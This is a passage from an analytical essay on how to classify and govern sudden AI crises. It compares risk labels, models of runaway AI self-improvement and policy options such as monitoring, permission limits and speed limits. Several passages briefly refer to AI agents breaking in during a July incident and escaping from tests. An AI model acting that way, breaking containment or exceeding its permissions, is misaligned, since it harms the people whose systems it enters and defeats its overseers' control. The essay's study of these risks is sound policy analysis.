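The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to change industry because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, giving people time to notice problems. They would control it mainly by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

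The July break-in gives their view some support, since ordinary monitoring and tighter permissions would probably have stopped the agents. But slow adoption is less of a safeguard inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. Anthropic reported that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. By August its systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent early in the year.

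Those shares still imply a modest acceleration. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)

At 26 per cent this is 1.35, at 80 per cent it is 5 and at 99 per cent it is 100. (This assumes that Anthropic's figure is a share of working time, which it may not be.) So the tasks that people still have to do limit the total until very few are left. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably expect those tasks to last a long time. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over many of them soon, but admit that there are no data on which will remain hard to automate.

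The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes much further in a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, which Häggström quotes at length. She leaves aside accidents and misuse and considers only scenarios in which AI becomes smarter than humans. The claim that this is likely by 2030 depends on machines that can build machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations such a machine would have to carry out, because anyone who knew would already have built it. She concludes that the claim is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

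Häggström, who works at the same institute, replied on November 7, 2026 that her argument would rule out concern about any future technology, because the only fact it uses about AI is that the technology doesn't exist yet. By the same reasoning, Rutherford would have been justified in dismissing atomic power, and Szilard and Albert Einstein would have had no basis for their August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Even forecasts of economic growth would lack a rational basis, since growth comes mainly from technology that nobody has invented yet. Häggström adds that inventors normally learn from failures, but people might not get a second attempt with an AI system able to end humanity.

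He is right about the argument as she states it. The argument also has a weakness specific to AI. Developers set up a training process that finds the operations a modern AI system uses to solve a problem, and they often cannot explain the result. They might build something smarter than themselves in the same way, without knowing beforehand how it would work.

Häggström's nuclear example supports him less than it appears to. By August 1939 physicists had split the uranium atom in the laboratory, so Roosevelt's correspondents had much better evidence than Szilard had in 1933. People also remember Szilard because he was right, and forget many inventors whose predicted machines never worked. One can reasonably ask whether the evidence about AI today is closer to that of 1933 or 1939. Hattiangadi's doubts about the date 2030 don't depend on her claim that no concern is rational.

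People also disagree about whether anyone should speculate about future AI at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes the objections that such speculation feeds hype, distracts from present harms and produces forecasts that predictably fail. It defends speculation that is limited to possibilities people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and society now. An escaped swarm of agents clearly falls within that limit, but a superintelligence may not.

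If Hattiangadi is right that no evidence points to machines smarter than people, and such machines arrive by 2030 anyway, they will be a black swan by Taleb's evidential test. Taleb advises becoming robust against black swans, so even if her premises are true, it does not follow that people can stop worrying.

### Would runaway research be a dragon-king?

The French physicist Didier Sornette thinks many crises people call black swans are partly predictable. He calls them dragon-kings, extreme events that are too large even for the power law that describes other events of their class, because a special mechanism produced them. "King" refers to their exceptional size, and "dragon" to their being a different kind of event from the rest.

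Under a power law, one mechanism produces small and large events, so a large one gives no distinctive warning. An epidemic that will kill millions begins much like one that will kill thousands. A dragon-king often comes from positive feedback, in which each change causes more of the same. In a stampede, each animal that starts running frightens others into joining it. Such a process may give measurable signs as it approaches a tipping point, such as slower recovery from small disturbances and larger fluctuations. Sornette has used this idea to look for signs that stock market bubbles are about to burst.

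AI systems that improve AI would be a clear case of positive feedback, and researchers have tried to work out when it would run away. Chan and colleagues describe it with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, doubling all the research done so far doubles the quality of AI software *r* times. Write *S* for the quality of the software and *R* for the total research so far, so that *S* = *R*^*r*. Once AI does all the research, the speed of research is proportional to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* is then proportional to

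*S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and progress continues at a constant rate. If *r* is larger, every improvement makes the next one come sooner:

| *r* | Time for each further doubling of software quality |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer than the one before |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter |
| 1.9 | 28 per cent shorter |

Historical data from three fields of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

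That condition is uncertain because the estimates rely on limited data and *r* may fall as the easy discoveries run out. Experiments also need computing power, which grows more slowly than software can improve, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion but is probably getting close.

The physicist's hope of a warning sign runs into a problem that Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives from a related model. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to that of an epidemic:

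*R*_AI = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a better AI system could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the expression is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, but if it is below 1, the improvement's effects fade.

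A company could be past this threshold for years while its progress looked ordinary. Suppose that each year of progress halves the productivity of further direct research, and that an improvement takes six months to reach the next system. With these invented numbers, solving Burtsev's equation shows that an extra gain would take nearly 14 years to double at *R*_AI = 1.1 and about 20 months at *R*_AI = 2. A company could also progress quickly without being anywhere near the threshold, by spending much more on computers and staff. Amodei's remark that progress has become drastically faster is therefore not enough to show that it has become self-reinforcing.

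Some of Burtsev's results are more reassuring. The time needed to develop a new system limits the acceleration, however much research a company does. At *R*_AI = 2, a gain can double at most about once per development cycle. A runaway phase can also end by itself as discoveries become harder, although a new scientific idea might start another.

His model does contain a warning sign of the sort Sornette looks for: the effects of an improvement fade more and more slowly as the threshold nears. But detecting this would require following individual improvements through several generations of AI systems, and there may be few generations to observe. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research, and no clear idea of which data they would need. The paper separates two kinds of progress that a single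 figure would hide: AI can become able to do more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. The second kind alone eventually stalls, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace.

One company's data may also fail to show that the industry has crossed the threshold. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and departing staff. The total is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, but each company's own records would show only the 0.7.

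Runaway research would therefore fit Sornette's mechanism well, but it is much less certain that it would give useful warning. Nobody can yet test statistically whether it would be a dragon-king, because that requires a record of many smaller events for comparison. The same event could be both a dragon-king and a grey swan, since "dragon-king" refers to what causes an event and the swan terms refer to what people could have known about it. If nobody measured its warning signs, a dragon-king would surprise people as much as any other disaster.

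### What a government would do under each label

A government that regards a sudden AI crisis as a black swan would spend little on predicting its form and more on surviving it. It could require hospitals, banks and power companies to be able to work for some weeks without the internet, and pay for factories that can make a vaccine against an unfamiliar germ. These measures would also help in an ordinary outage or a natural pandemic, but they would help much less against an AI system that nobody could switch off. If the danger is extinction, the argument about ruin that Taleb and his colleagues used in January 2020 would justify strict limits early on, however uncertain the danger. Taleb does not seem to have applied this argument to AI in public.

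Large cyberattacks and further escapes from tests are white swans, so a government has no reason to wait before acting. It can require AI companies to limit their agents' permissions, monitor those agents, keep records that the agents cannot alter, and report break-ins promptly. These measures cost little compared with the damage from such incidents.

If officials see runaway research as a grey swan, they most urgently need information. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their methods are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Burtsev's example of the two companies is a reason to collect these figures in one place. Anyone who hopes to see a dragon-king's warning signs needs them too. Officials should also decide beforehand what evidence would make them act or stand down. Russell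 Alexander asked that question about swine flu in 1976, and nobody answered it.

A government that sees the crisis as a grey rhino would pass laws now. Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for such laws: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on speed to prevent fully self-improving AI, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. Speed limits would delay medical and other benefits and might let a country without them take the lead. Karpf's objection also applies here, because companies that write their own limits will tend to choose ones that suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose the strictest controls, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies concentrates power and leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. They would rather focus on resilience.

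In their July letter, the employees make a request suited to a grey swan, although the letter sounds like a warning about a grey rhino. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories want mechanisms for slowing down in future and do not ask anyone to slow down now. In 1976, Alexander similarly wanted to separate making a vaccine from using it. Inspectors, agreed measurements and a treaty with China would take years to prepare, but an intelligence explosion might take months. A government that waits for proof that one has started will therefore probably have no means of slowing it.
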